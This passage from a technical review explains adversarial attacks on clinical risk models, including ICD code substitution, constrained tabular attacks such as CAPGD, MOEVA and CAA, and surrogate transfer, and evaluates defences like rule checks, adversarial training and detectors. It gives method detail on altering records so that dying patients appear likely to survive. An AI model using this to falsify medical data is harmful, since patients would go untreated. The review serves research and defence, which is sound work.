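FEAT, the attack from Bao and colleagues, can replace a code with one from a different category. They tested it on a model that predicts heart failure from patient histories, using data from 7,314 patients whose histories contain 4,130 different ICD-9 codes. It had a success rate of 94% while changing at most six codes.

FEAT treats each promising code like a slot machine with an unknown payout. It repeatedly chooses the code with the highest value of

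average gain + √(α × variance of the gain × log t / n) + log t / n

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the attack has tried that code. The last two terms favour codes with few trials, and α controls how much the attack explores. After a few rounds, FEAT recalculates the gradient and draws up a new list of promising codes.

| Attack | Access | Success rate | Queries per patient | Time per patient |
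|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEAT | white-box | 94% | 20 | 0.35 seconds |
| FEAT-B, which picks candidates at random | black-box | 94% | 7,108 | 167 seconds |
| Exhaustive greedy search | black-box | 84% | 58,000 | 482 seconds |

The greedy search may have come last because every attack had a limit of 1,000 seconds per patient.

The category rule is a plausible reason for the gap between FEAT and MedAttacker, because an attacker without it can delete a serious diagnosis or insert an unrelated one. Access to gradients can't explain the gap, since FEAT-B matched FEAT without using them. The patients, the models and the number of accessible visits also differed, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to the rule.

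### Does a code from the same category mean the same thing?

Ye and colleagues argue that replacements from the same category keep an altered history believable. They describe one patient with six visits and 23 codes, for whom three replacements lowered HiTANet's heart failure risk from 0.70 to 0.33:

| Original code | Replacement |
|---|---|
| 305.00 alcohol abuse | 303.93 alcohol dependence, in remission |
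| 724.2 low back pain | 723.8 other disorders of the neck region |
| 496 chronic airway obstruction | 491.8 other chronic bronchitis |

They say these pairs share an ICD-9 category, but the first three digits of the codes differ in every pair. The shared categories come from the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), which sorts thousands of codes into a few hundred broader groups.

The lung diagnoses are close in meaning, since chronic bronchitis is a common form of airway obstruction. Replacing a diagnosis of back pain with one of neck pain changes the meaning but should hardly affect the risk of heart failure, so a large change in the model's prediction would be good evidence of a flaw.

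The alcohol codes are different because heavy drinking can damage the heart and somebody in remission has stopped, so a lower risk might be reasonable. The altered history is slightly odd, though, because the patient is in remission at the second visit but has a code for alcohol abuse at the next two. Ye and colleagues give only the combined effect of the three changes, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the alcohol code.

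Some models would give the same output after any of these replacements. *MiME* (2018), which also predicts heart failure, first converts ICD-9 diagnosis codes into 388 CCS categories, so replacing a code with another from the same category leaves the input unchanged. However, the model can no longer use medically important differences within a category, and an attacker can still add, remove or replace whole categories.

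### Attacking predictions of survival time

Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *SurvAttack*, give clearer examples of codes that are close relatives but not interchangeable. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes without complications have the codes 250.01 and 250.00, and open and closed fractures of the neck of the femur are also neighbours. SurvAttack therefore uses two filters. A new code must be a sibling of an existing one in the medical ontology, a tree that divides broad groups of codes into narrower ones. The two must also often occur together, with

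P(new code | existing code) > 0.75

This filter can allow one code to replace another but block the reverse. Suppose 100 patients have a rare code, and 90 of them also have a common sibling code that appears in 1,000 patients. The attack may replace the rare code with the common one, because 90% of patients with the rare code have both, but not the reverse, because only 9% of patients with the common code do. The filter blocks replacing type 1 diabetes with type 2, because few patients have both. But codes that occur together can still mean different things, such as a disease and its complication, so the filter is better suited to adding codes than to replacing them.

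SurvAttack targets survival models, which predict how long it will be until an event, in this case acute kidney injury. It scores each possible change by

change in predicted time × e^(λ × similarity)

where λ sets the importance of keeping the histories similar. A neural network turns the original and altered histories into lists of numbers and compares them, and 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. The attack makes the highest-scoring changes first and stops when it reaches the desired prediction or when further changes would take the similarity below 0.90.

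To disrupt a whole group of patients, SurvAttack tries to reverse their ranking. The usual measure is the c-index, the share of comparable pairs that the model puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking scores 0. The attack covered 3,549 patients:

| Model | c-index before | After random changes | After SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
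| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

These results depend on the attacker knowing which patients will have a kidney injury and when, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction. About 84% of the patients had no kidney injury during the observation period. SurvAttack shortens the predicted times of those patients and raises the predicted times of the others above them, in an order based on when their injuries happened.

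Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues reply that an attacker could use doctors' judgement or an earlier analysis to identify urgent patients, which would allow a cruder version of the attack. When they tested only patients who developed an injury, the c-index fell from 0.55 to 0.46 for CoxCC and from 0.55 to 0.41 for DeepSurv, but it still fell to about 0.06 for the other two models.

### High similarity after many changes

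In one patient's history of 44 codes, SurvAttack removed two codes, replaced four and added five. Despite these extensive edits, the similarity score was still 0.96. The network that calculates the score was trained to predict survival, so the score may not reflect differences that a doctor would notice at once. Neither *SurvAttack* nor *MedAttacker* reports asking doctors to judge the altered histories.

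SurvAttack most often added code 410, for a heart attack, which appeared in 12.4% of attacks. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite research that heart attacks raise the risk of acute kidney injury 2.6-fold, so a model that predicts an earlier injury after this code is added is making a reasonable prediction from false information. Because a heart attack is a major event, adding one also changes the meaning of the patient's history, even if the patient already has a related heart condition.

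They also conclude that the last visit matters most to the models, because it received more than half of the changes. But it may have received more changes simply because it contains more codes. In the patient with 44 codes, the last visit had 34 of them (77%) but only seven of the 11 changes (64%).

### Newer models and other ways to alter codes

Few new attacks on coded histories seem to have appeared in 2025 and 2026, and the named models in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier. Newer foundation models train on large collections of records and can then perform many tasks. According to the project page for *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026), these models typically treat each code as a separate symbol and ignore the hierarchy of diseases, so they have to learn from the data that two types of diabetes are related. The paper addresses this weakness,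 which could matter for attacks that replace codes.

One of the paper's remedies adds symbols for the broader levels of the hierarchy. Replacing a code with a closely related one would then leave some of the symbols unchanged, which might reduce the effect. This possibility is worth testing, but it doesn't show that the models are robust.

An attacker may not need to edit the codes if software assigns them from doctors' notes. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (2020) shows how misspelled words in a note can change which codes are assigned. In one example, chronic kidney disease dropped out of the five most likely codes after the attack, and the list included diabetes and a urinary tract infection instead. A risk model that received those codes would be using a false history in which every code is valid. *Adversarial Ontology* (2026) argues that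 classification systems such as ICD-10 are themselves a neglected target, and that administrative AI tools already measurably distort the resulting data.

Language-model agents use records differently, searching them with database queries or short programs. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) tested agents on pairs of clean and noisy questions about hospital records, and average success fell from 62.2% on the clean questions to 37.9% on the noisy ones. The noise was not adversarial, and some of it was in the questions instead of the records, so the drop doesn't show how well agents would withstand a few deliberately altered codes.

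## Attacks that keep an intensive-care record valid

MedAttacker and SurvAttack tried to keep altered histories believable by allowing only codes related to the originals. Intensive-care tables need other rules, because several columns often summarise the same measurement. For example, one column may hold a patient's lowest heart rate of the day and another the highest. An attack that raises the first and lowers the second can produce a minimum above the maximum, and a one-line check would reject that record.

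*Constrained Adaptive Attack* describes two attacks that account for such rules as they search. CAPGD follows the gradient, and CAA combines CAPGD with an older evolutionary search called MOEVA.

### Turning rules into penalties

CAPGD and MOEVA convert each rule into a penalty that is zero if the record obeys the rule and grows the further the record is from obeying it.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
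| a equals b | the size of a − b |
| a is at most b | max(0, a − b) |
| two rules must both hold | the sum of their penalties |
| at least one of two rules must hold | the smaller of their penalties |

CAPGD then looks for a record that maximises

classifier's error − total penalty

Here is an invented example. A patient's heart rate ranged from 88 to 96 beats per minute, and an attack has moved the two values to 95 and 91. The penalty is therefore 4. Raising the lowest value by another beat would increase the classifier's error by 0.3 but add 1 to the penalty, for a net loss of 0.7. Lowering the highest value by a beat would gain 0.2 and also cost 1, for a net loss of 0.8. The attack therefore reverses direction. With a step size of 2, it moves the values by 1.4 and 1.6 beats per step:

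| | Lowest heart rate | Highest heart rate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 88 | 96 | 0 |
| After the attack's first steps | 95.0 | 91.0 | 4.0 |
| One step later | 93.6 | 92.6 | 1.0 |
| Two steps later | 92.2 | 94.2 | 0 |

The record is now valid, so the penalty no longer has any effect and the classifier's error again moves the two values closer together. They are equal at 93.4 after two more steps, and the next step breaks the rule again. A penalty makes invalid records less likely but can't rule them out, so the attack also needs a validity check at the end.

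### Repairing the heart-rate columns

Penalties work badly for rules that require equality, because a step rarely produces exactly the right value. CAPGD therefore repairs the record after each step. If a rule requires one feature to equal an expression of the others, the attack calculates the expression and overwrites the feature with the result.

Suppose the table also has a column for the heart-rate range, with the rule

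range = highest − lowest

The original range was 8. After the attack moves the lowest value to 92.2 and the highest to 94.2, the repair changes the range to 2.0, which makes the three columns consistent again.

The repair always overwrites the feature on the left of the equals sign, so the way a rule is written determines which feature changes. If the rule were "highest = lowest + range" and the range were still 8, the repair would raise the highest heart rate to 100.2 and undo the attack's change to it.

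CAPGD's repair step doesn't fix violated inequalities, so if a record's lowest heart rate exceeds its highest, the attack relies on the penalty to correct the order. On the intensive-care table described below, leaving out the repair changed the results by at most 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that most of the table's rules are inequalities. The effect was larger on a table of loans, where one network's robust accuracy was 6.3% with the repair and 30.4% without it.

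### One round of CAPGD

Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the objective and move the record in that direction.
2. If the record is now too far from the original, pull it back to the edge of the allowed distance.
3. Combine three-quarters of this move with a quarter of the previous one, so that the attack keeps some momentum, and check the distance again.
4. Repair the features that must equal an expression of others.

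When the total distance exceeds the limit, the attack shrinks every change by the same proportion. If the distance is 0.8 and the limit is 0.5, it multiplies each change by 0.625.

The attack's first step can be up to twice the limit. The attack halves its step size when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have improved the objective, or when the best result so far has stopped improving. It runs for ten rounds from the original record and again from a random starting point nearby. An altered record counts as a success only if it obeys every rule, lies within the allowed distance and gets a wrong prediction. Otherwise, the model's prediction counts as correct.

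These refinements made the attack much more effective on the intensive-care table. An earlier gradient attack with penalties lowered the robust accuracy of one network, TabNet, only from 79.7% to 76.0%, whereas CAPGD lowered it to 10.2%. Without the adaptive step size, CAPGD lowered it only to 42.3%. LowProFool, which ignores relations between features, had no measurable effect on any of the five networks.

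### An evolutionary search with three aims

MOEVA doesn't need a gradient. It starts with a population of altered copies of one patient's record, combines and mutates them, and keeps the best for the next generation. The best copies have a low predicted probability for the true class, a short distance from the original record and a low total penalty.

These aims conflict, so the search keeps a variety of candidates. In this invented example, the model predicts death when the risk is above 0.5, and the distance limit is also 0.5:

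| Candidate | Predicted risk of death | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 3 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1 |

Candidate D is worse than B in all three respects, so the search discards it first. None of the others is a successful attack yet, since A is too far from the original, B doesn't flip the prediction and C breaks a rule. But a mixture of A and B might have a risk of 0.48 and a distance of 0.45, which would make it a successful attack.

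With its usual settings, MOEVA creates 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations, which takes about 10,000 queries per patient. It requires the rules and the model's probabilities, but not the model's parameters.

CAA runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only for the patients whose predictions CAPGD failed to flip. The time saved depends on the model. Attacking TabNet on the intensive-care data took 25 seconds with CAA and 77 seconds with MOEVA alone. Attacking STG, a network that resisted CAPGD better, took 59 seconds with CAA and 64 seconds with MOEVA alone.

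### Dying patients whom the model predicts will survive

In 2025, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested nine models on WIDS, a table of 91,713 intensive-care records from a 2020 data-science competition. The models use the table's 186 features to predict whether a patient will survive. The paper counts 31 rules that link the features, although its appendix gives 30.

The positive class is death. The researchers attacked only the records of patients who died, about 8.6% of the total, and measured recall, the share of these patients whom the model still identified. A successful attack therefore makes a dying patient look likely to survive, which is the more dangerous direction. (The paper also describes the attacker's aim as making predictions positive, but that would raise recall, so it must be a slip.)

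In the table below, the last column gives the attack success rate, calculated from the recall before and after CAA.

| Model | Type | Recall before | After CAPGD | After CAA | Correct predictions flipped by CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | neural network | 77.6% | 64.2% | 63.6% | 18% |
| RLN | neural network | 77.5% | 62.1% | 60.9% | 21% |
| VIME | neural network | 72.3% | 50.7% | 50.3% | 30% |
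| TabTransformer | neural network | 75.5% | 47.5% | 46.0% | 39% |
| XGBoost | tree ensemble | 80.4% | – | 35.7% | 56% |
| TabPFNv2 | foundation model | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% | 56% |
| TabICL | foundation model | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% | 60% |
| Random forest | tree ensemble | 49.3% | – | 11.0% | 78% |
| TabNet | neural network | 79.7% | 7.9% | 5.5% | 93% |

XGBoost had the highest recall on the original records, but after the attack it identified only 36 of every 100 dying patients. TabNet, whose recall had been almost as high, identified only five or six, while STG still identified 64. The five neural networks include both the most and the least robust models, so knowing that a hospital uses a neural network is little help in predicting how easily an attacker could fool it.

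TabPFNv2 and TabICL, both from 2025, are tabular foundation models pre-trained on many synthetic tables. To make a prediction, each model takes a new patient's record and a set of labelled records, called the context, and needs no further training. In these tests the context held up to 10,000 records. The attacker could read the context but not change it, though defenders can change it to make the model more resistant to attack.

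How robust these two models appear depends heavily on the attack. CAPGD left TabPFNv2 with a recall of 49.2%, about the same as VIME, but MOEVA then found further flips that reduced it to 30.8%. MOEVA lowered recall on the five ordinary networks by at most another 2.4 points. Testing TabPFNv2 with gradients alone would therefore greatly overstate its robustness.

### A limit on distance, not on the number of features

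The limit in these tests was a straight-line distance of 0.5, so the results don't show how many features the attacks changed. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, all of these changes use up exactly the same allowance:

- one feature by half its range
- four features by a quarter of their range
- 100 features by a twentieth of their range
- all 186 features by about 3.7% of their range

Recall after CAA therefore can't be used as a point on a curve of accuracy against k. Moving three features across their entire range is a distance of 1.73, well outside the limit, so STG's 63.6% could greatly overstate its recall against an attacker who can do that.

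Distance also works differently for categories than for measurements. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* points out that switching a category always produces a large, fixed distance, which is 1.41 when each category has its own column. A limit of 0.5 would then rule out changing even one category, although a clerk could do it with a single click.

A record that obeys 31 rules may still look strange to a doctor, because the rules can't cover most of the relations among 186 features. The two papers that used WIDS do not report any review of the altered records by clinicians.

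Adding rules can greatly weaken a gradient attack. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* also used a table of network traffic with 360 rules, 324 of which compare statistics such as minimums and maximums, like the heart-rate rule. When CAPGD had to obey only a tenth of those 324 rules, it reduced VIME's robust accuracy to 11.3%. With half of them, robust accuracy was 93.2%, and with all of them, CAPGD had no effect. But CAA still reduced VIME's robust accuracy to 19.0%, so the rules had mostly obstructed the gradient attack without making the model robust.

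### Larger limits and longer searches

The 2024 paper repeated the WIDS attack on the five neural networks with different distance limits. The table gives recall after CAA:

| Network | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 1 | Limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 70.3% | 63.8% | 50.2% | 7.8% |
| RLN | 69.8% | 60.9% | 41.5% | 2.2% |
| VIME | 61.4% | 50.3% | 27.8% | 8.4% |
| TabTransformer | 61.9% | 45.9% | 22.6% | 2.6% |
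| TabNet | 29.4% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 5.2% |

Doubling the limit from 0.5 to 1 cut the remaining recall of the first four networks by between a fifth and a half. The recall of the two foundation models also kept falling, but more slowly than at lower limits. A limit of 5 barely restricts an attacker, who could move 25 features across their entire range. The altered record may then have little to do with the patient.

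TabNet's recall appears to rise from 1.9% to 5.2% when the limit goes from 1 to 5. This can't be a real improvement, because the larger limit allows every record that the smaller one does. The attack must have missed flips that it found at the smaller limit. According to the paper, rules that contradict one another can lead to invalid records when the limit is large.

A longer search had less effect on WIDS. Running MOEVA for 1,000 generations instead of 100 lowered the recall of the five networks by 1.6 to 4.7 points. But a short search can still greatly overstate a model's robustness. On the network-traffic data, RLN's robust accuracy was 94.0% after 100 generations, 24.1% after 200 and almost zero after 1,000.

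Longer searches don't always produce stronger attacks. On the loan data, TabTransformer's robust accuracy was 7.9% after 100 generations and 10.5% after 1,000. MOEVA had discarded successful records in favour of others that scored better on one of its three objectives. A population ten times larger solved the problem but took 3.4 times as long.

### Why a search can fool tree ensembles

Random forests resisted some of the earlier attacks. Changing a single gene never made scRF misclassify, and ZOO's small probes barely affected the forests that Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi trained. But on WIDS, CAA flipped 78% of the random forest's correct predictions of death.

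The earlier attacks made changes that were too small to cross the trees' thresholds or that affected only one feature. MOEVA tries changes of many sizes to many features at once. When a change crosses a threshold, a few trees change their output and the predicted risk falls slightly. The search is more likely to keep that change and build on it in later generations. MOEVA doesn't need the thresholds' locations, because the predicted probabilities shift when a change crosses one.

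This kind of attack also works well under a limit on distance. Algorithms that build trees place thresholds between values that occur in the training data, so an ordinary patient's values are likely to be close to many thresholds. If the useful thresholds are 0.1 away on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can cross one in each of 25 features without exceeding a distance of 0.5, since √(25 × 0.1²) = 0.5.

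The random forest may have been especially easy to fool because, even without an attack, it identified only half of the deaths. Many of the patients it did identify could have scored only just above the threshold.

Even these results may overstate how robust the tree ensembles are. Trees have no useful gradient, so CAA could attack them only with MOEVA and not with CAPGD, its other component. On WIDS, MOEVA alone was less effective than CAPGD against the 2024 paper's five neural networks. For example, TabTransformer's recall fell to 59.2% with MOEVA and 48.0% with CAPGD.

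### Attacks through a surrogate model

An attacker without access to the hospital's model can run CAA on a surrogate model and submit the altered record to the hospital's model once. The record stays valid because the rules and the distance limit don't depend on the model, so the attack fails only if the hospital's model classifies the record correctly.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested every combination of its nine models. This table shows the recall of three of them on WIDS:

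| Model used to craft the records | Random forest (49.3% before) | XGBoost (80.4% before) | STG (77.6% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 11.0% | 35.7% | 63.6% |
| TabNet | 11.9% | 67.4% | 77.0% |
| TabICL | 27.7% | 56.7% | 75.4% |
| TabPFNv2 | 29.0% | 57.3% | 76.5% |
| RLN | 46.9% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| XGBoost | 33.6% | – | 76.8% |
| Random forest | – | 72.3% | 77.6% |

Attacking through a surrogate usually works less well than attacking the target directly, but the best surrogate can be surprising. Attacks through TabNet worked almost as well against the random forest as direct attacks did. Against XGBoost, the two foundation models were the best surrogates, ahead of even the random forest.

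Records crafted against the random forest had no effect on STG. MOEVA favours records close to the originals, so the successful ones may lie only just past the forest's thresholds. Such small changes would barely change the output of a network that responds smoothly.

Surrogates can also be used to check direct attacks. In the 2024 tests on loan data, a direct attack reduced the random forest's robust accuracy to 22.3%, while records crafted on a neural network reduced it to 5.3%. The direct attack had therefore missed many changes that would have flipped the forest's predictions.

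Foundation models are convenient surrogates because the attacker doesn't have to train them. An attacker could target a hospital that uses TabPFNv2 by running the same model with a different context. Recall on WIDS fell to 30.8% when the attacker had the hospital's exact context, to 35.4% with other patients from the same training data, and to 36.9% with a tenth of the context. A leaked extract of about a thousand patients could therefore be nearly as useful as the full context. The gap was larger for TabICL, where recall was 30.5% with the exact context and 50.4% with a tenth of it.

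### Learning the rules from the data

Somebody has to write the rules that CAPGD and MOEVA use. *CaFA* instead learns them from the training data. Its rules, called denial constraints, list combinations that shouldn't occur when a record is compared with another one. In a hospital table, the program might learn this rule:

No patient is at least as heavy as another, no taller, and has a lower BMI.

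Each real patient then sets a bound on the altered record. If a real patient weighs 80 kg, is 170 cm tall and has a BMI of 27.7, a record with 85 kg and 168 cm can't have a BMI below 27.7. The correct value is 30.1, but the learned rule only approximates the BMI formula, so an attacker could still write 28 unless another patient provides a tighter bound.

To save time, CaFA compares each feature only with the same feature in another record, so it can't directly represent the rule that a patient's lowest heart rate must not exceed the highest.

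CaFA first alters the record with a version of projected gradient descent adapted to tabular data. Each numerical feature can change by at most a thirtieth of its range, whole numbers stay whole, and categorical features switch entirely from one category to another. The attack repeats this procedure many times, and after each run it freezes the feature that contributes least, as measured by the gradient times the change, divided by the feature's range. Finally, a logic solver searches for values that satisfy all the learned rules while altering as few additional features as possible.

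CaFA changed 15% to 30% of features on average. The same share of WIDS would be 28 to 56 features, but the experiment doesn't establish whether that range would hold there. It attacked only neural networks, on three datasets with 10 to 13 features each, covering phishing websites, bank customers and incomes. The researchers who tested foundation models on WIDS considered CaFA but found that it couldn't handle the number of constraints in their datasets.

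Learned rules also reject some genuine records and accept some invalid ones. On the bank data, the chosen set of 5,000 rules accepted 88% of genuine customer records and rejected 75% of records in which the researchers had deliberately broken a known rule. A set of 3.5 million rules rejected every broken record but accepted only 14% of genuine ones. In intensive care, such rules would probably reject genuine records from many of the most unusual patients. A test that counts those records as impossible could make a model look safer than it is.

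To test CaFA in practice, the researchers tried to rebuild 11 real phishing pages to match its altered records, and succeeded with up to about 55% of them. Using the learned rules worked no better than just changing fewer features, partly because the program had missed subtle relations, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of links.

### Staying close to real records

The on-manifold attack uses a variational autoencoder instead of explicit rules to keep a record valid. The attack compresses the record into 8 or 16 numbers, changes those numbers slightly, and reconstructs a full record from them. Because the autoencoder has learned which values occur together, the reconstructed record should resemble real ones.

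On the income data, the on-manifold attack succeeded 51.0% of the time against a simple neural network, and 16.5% of its altered records were outliers. Ordinary projected gradient descent succeeded 95.8% of the time, but 78.2% of its records were outliers. Multiplying each success rate by the share of records that weren't outliers gives 42.6% for the on-manifold attack and 20.8% for projected gradient descent.

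The comparison favours the new attack because the researchers used the same autoencoder to produce the attack's records and to identify outliers. A plausibility test that didn't rely on that autoencoder would be fairer.

The compressed form makes it hard to change only a few features, since each of its numbers can affect several columns of the reconstructed record. The researchers tried an L1 penalty on the total change. At its strongest setting, the penalty reduced the total change from 4.45 to 2.55, but the average number of changed features fell only from 4.66 to 4.55 out of 12. The success rate fell from 51% to 29% because the smaller changes were often too weak to flip the prediction.

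None of the six datasets was medical, but the result for a German credit table with only 1,000 records may be the most relevant to medicine. The autoencoder couldn't learn to reconstruct these records accurately, and the attack's success rate was at most 13.4%, compared with at least 87% for ordinary gradient attacks. Many clinical tables are about as small, so a low success rate for this attack on such a table would be poor evidence that the model is robust.

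### Keeping dependent features consistent

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) handles features that depend on others without an exact formula by training regression models to predict each dependent feature from those that influence it. When an attack changes an influencing feature, the regression model supplies a new value for the dependent one. This works only if no feature depends on itself, directly or through other features.

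The paper's tests for unusual values and unusual feature importance compare an altered record only with genuine records of the class the model now assigns to it. For example, a lactate of 6 mmol/L might not be unusual among all intensive-care patients, but it would be among those a model predicts will survive.

The experiments tested seven attacks on four tree-based models using three datasets, one of which came from intensive care. Two of the attacks query the target model repeatedly, while the other five craft records on a surrogate model and need only one query to the target.

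## Detecting altered records and training models to resist them

Rule checks can't catch an altered record that still satisfies the rules, but many attacks aren't designed to produce such records. Of the 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, only 28 considered relations between features, and only 13 considered fixed attributes, ranges and relations together. The review also cites a finding that up to 99% of the records from some generative models broke such rules. Rule checks are therefore a sensible first defence, as long as they aren't the only one.

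### Checks before the record reaches the model

| Check | What it stops | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges and types | an age of 200, a fractional age, a gene value of 300,000 | a glucose value of 106 instead of 118 |
| Relations between features | a lowest heart rate above the highest, a BMI that doesn't match height and weight | records from attacks that follow the same rules, such as CAPGD and CAA |
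| Comparison with earlier results | a BMI that rises from 30 to 67 in a week | changes within normal variation, a patient's first results |
| Repeat measurement | a false value for something that staff can still measure | false diagnosis codes, tampering that also affects the repeat |
| Log of changes | edits after the laboratory released the result | a false value typed in at the start, edits through a stolen account |

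Software can handle an impossible value by rejecting the record or by clipping, which means replacing the value with the nearest one that occurs in real data. Clipping would probably have kept the single-cell neural network from misclassifying cells with aberrant gene values. But it also removes evidence that the record was altered, so the software should flag the record as well.

A laboratory that compares each result with the previous one has to decide how large a change is suspicious. Suppose a person's glucose varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5%, and the instrument adds an error of 2%. The combined standard deviation is √(5² + 2²) = 5.4%. The difference between two results has a standard deviation of √2 × 5.4% = 7.6%, and about 95% of genuine differences are within 1.96 times that, or 15%. The first invented example lowers glucose from 118 to 106, a change of only 10%,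 so a 15% limit would miss it. An 8% limit would catch it, but would also flag almost 3 in 10 genuine pairs of results.

The comparison is less useful in intensive care, where real values can change sharply within hours. The patients whose values change most are often the ones who most need attention, so a flag should prompt a review rather than automatic rejection.

Repeating a blood test can reveal an altered result without any assumption about what the values should look like. If the recorded glucose is 106 and the repeat test gives 119, the 106 was probably wrong, whatever the cause. Staff should read the new result directly from the instrument, because malware that altered the first result could alter the second. But repeat tests can't verify a diagnosis from five years ago, and repeating a whole gene-expression profile is expensive.

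A log of who changed each entry can help investigators trace a false value even when the value is plausible. It wouldn't have blocked the false entries in the German liver scandal, because the insiders had permission to enter data, but it would have recorded who made them.

Dyrmishi and colleagues describe constraint augmentation, a defence designed specifically for tables. It adds columns that work like a checksum. For example, a new column could be 1 if exactly one of two conditions is true, glucose above 110 or BMI above 30. For a patient with a glucose value of 118 and a BMI of 29, the column is 1. If an attacker lowers glucose to 106 and leaves the column alone, the record is inconsistent because the column should now be 0. The defence fails if the attacker knows the rule and updates the column. It also fails if the attacker changes glucose before the software calculates the column,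 because the software then produces a matching value.

### Training on the worst allowed changes

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the input. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the worst that the limits allow:

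min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed x′ of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ]

An invented example shows how this can change which model is chosen. Model A uses only glucose, with a weight of 4. Model B uses four features, each with a weight of 1. The attacker can lower one feature by up to 0.6, and the loss for a sick patient is ln(1 + e^(−score)).

| Model | Original score | Original loss | Worst score | Worst loss |
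|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.13 | −0.4 | 0.91 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.26 |

Model A has the lower loss on the original record, so ordinary training selects it. Adversarial training selects model B because no single change to the record can raise its loss much.

For a linear model, sorting the features finds the worst change exactly. For other models, the training program runs an attack on some of the training records, keeps their true diagnoses and adjusts the parameters to classify the altered records correctly. It then repeats the attack, since the updated model may no longer misclassify the old alterations. A model trained against a weak attack learns to resist only weak attacks.

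*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports what this did for five neural networks on WIDS, the intensive-care table. The figures are recall, the share of dying patients whom the model identifies:

| Network | No attack, before training | No attack, after training | CAA, before training | CAA, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5% | 77.3% | 46.0% | 65.2% |
| RLN | 77.5% | 78.0% | 60.9% | 66.6% |
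| VIME | 72.3% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| TabNet | 79.7% | 98.4% | 5.5% | 58.5% |
| STG | 77.6% | 62.6% | 63.6% | 45.1% |

TabTransformer clearly benefited, and its recall without an attack did not fall. VIME hardly changed. STG, previously the most robust of the five, became worse both with and without an attack.

TabNet's result looks like the best of the five networks, but it is hard to interpret because the comparison leaves out the number of false alarms. A model that predicted death for every patient would have a recall of 100% under any attack, and TabNet's jump to 98.4% on unaltered records suggests that it had moved in that direction. On the loan data, the same kind of training left TabNet with a recall of zero, so it identified none of the positive cases.

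Results on fraud data were more encouraging. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) reports that its method prevented performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks and reduced performance by less than 7% when there was no attack.

### Changing the weights or the context

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested two defences for these models, one that trains the model's weights and one that trains its context of labelled records.

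Adversarial fine-tuning splits the labelled patients into groups, gives the model all but one group as context, attacks the records in the remaining group and adjusts the model's weights to classify them correctly. It repeats this until every group has been attacked, then draws new groups for the next pass.

Adversarial in-context learning uses the same rotation but doesn't update the weights. It replaces the original records in the context with altered ones, keeping their true labels. For example, the context might include the record of a dying patient, altered to look safe but still labelled as a death. When a real attacker alters another record in a similar way, the model has an example to compare it with. The process runs for up to 20 passes, and each new attack starts from the original records, so the changes don't build up.

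This table gives recall on WIDS when the defender trained against CAA, the full attack:

| Model and defence | No attack | After CAPGD | After CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, undefended | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| TabPFNv2, new weights | 73.3% | 38.2% | 31.1% |
| TabPFNv2, new context | 70.7% | 65.7% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, undefended | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% |
| TabICL, new weights | 71.6% | 44.1% | 32.2% |
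| TabICL, new context | 76.2% | 60.0% | 54.7% |

Changing the context helped both models a lot, but changing the weights barely helped. The paper attributes this to the models relying more on their context than on their weights for new tasks. The test was fairly demanding because the attacker could move records a distance of 0.5, while the defender had trained against changes of only 0.3.

The new context slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered records, from 85.8% to 85.4% for TabPFNv2 and from 83.6% to 81.5% for TabICL. For every 100 deaths that TabICL predicted correctly, its false alarms rose from about 211 to 240. A hospital might accept that in exchange for the extra protection, but its nurses would have more false alarms to answer.

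Training against a weaker attack can make a model seem more robust than it is. On the phishing data, building a new context for TabPFNv2 using CAPGD alone raised recall after a CAPGD attack from 47.6% to 94.7%. Recall after the stronger CAA rose only from 25.2% to 25.9%.

None of these experiments limits the number of changed features. A model trained against one kind of change may still be vulnerable to another, as in the earlier experiment with boosted trees and handwritten digits. A hospital worried about someone falsifying two or three laboratory values would need to train and test its model against that specific attack.

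### Detectors that run beside the model

A detector leaves the diagnostic model as it is and judges whether somebody has altered the input. Wawrowski, Biczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data*, built one that needs only the model's inputs and outputs, plus labelled data. It works in three steps:

1. Before any attack, build a surrogate model from clean records. The surrogate uses 2,500 small sets of features, each nearly sufficient to reproduce the real model's decisions.
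2. For each new record, find its neighbours, the earlier records that match it on these sets. Measure how many neighbours it has, how certain the surrogate is, and how well the real model's prediction agrees with the neighbours' true classes.
3. Combine the measurements for a whole batch of records, and let a tree ensemble decide whether the batch is clean.

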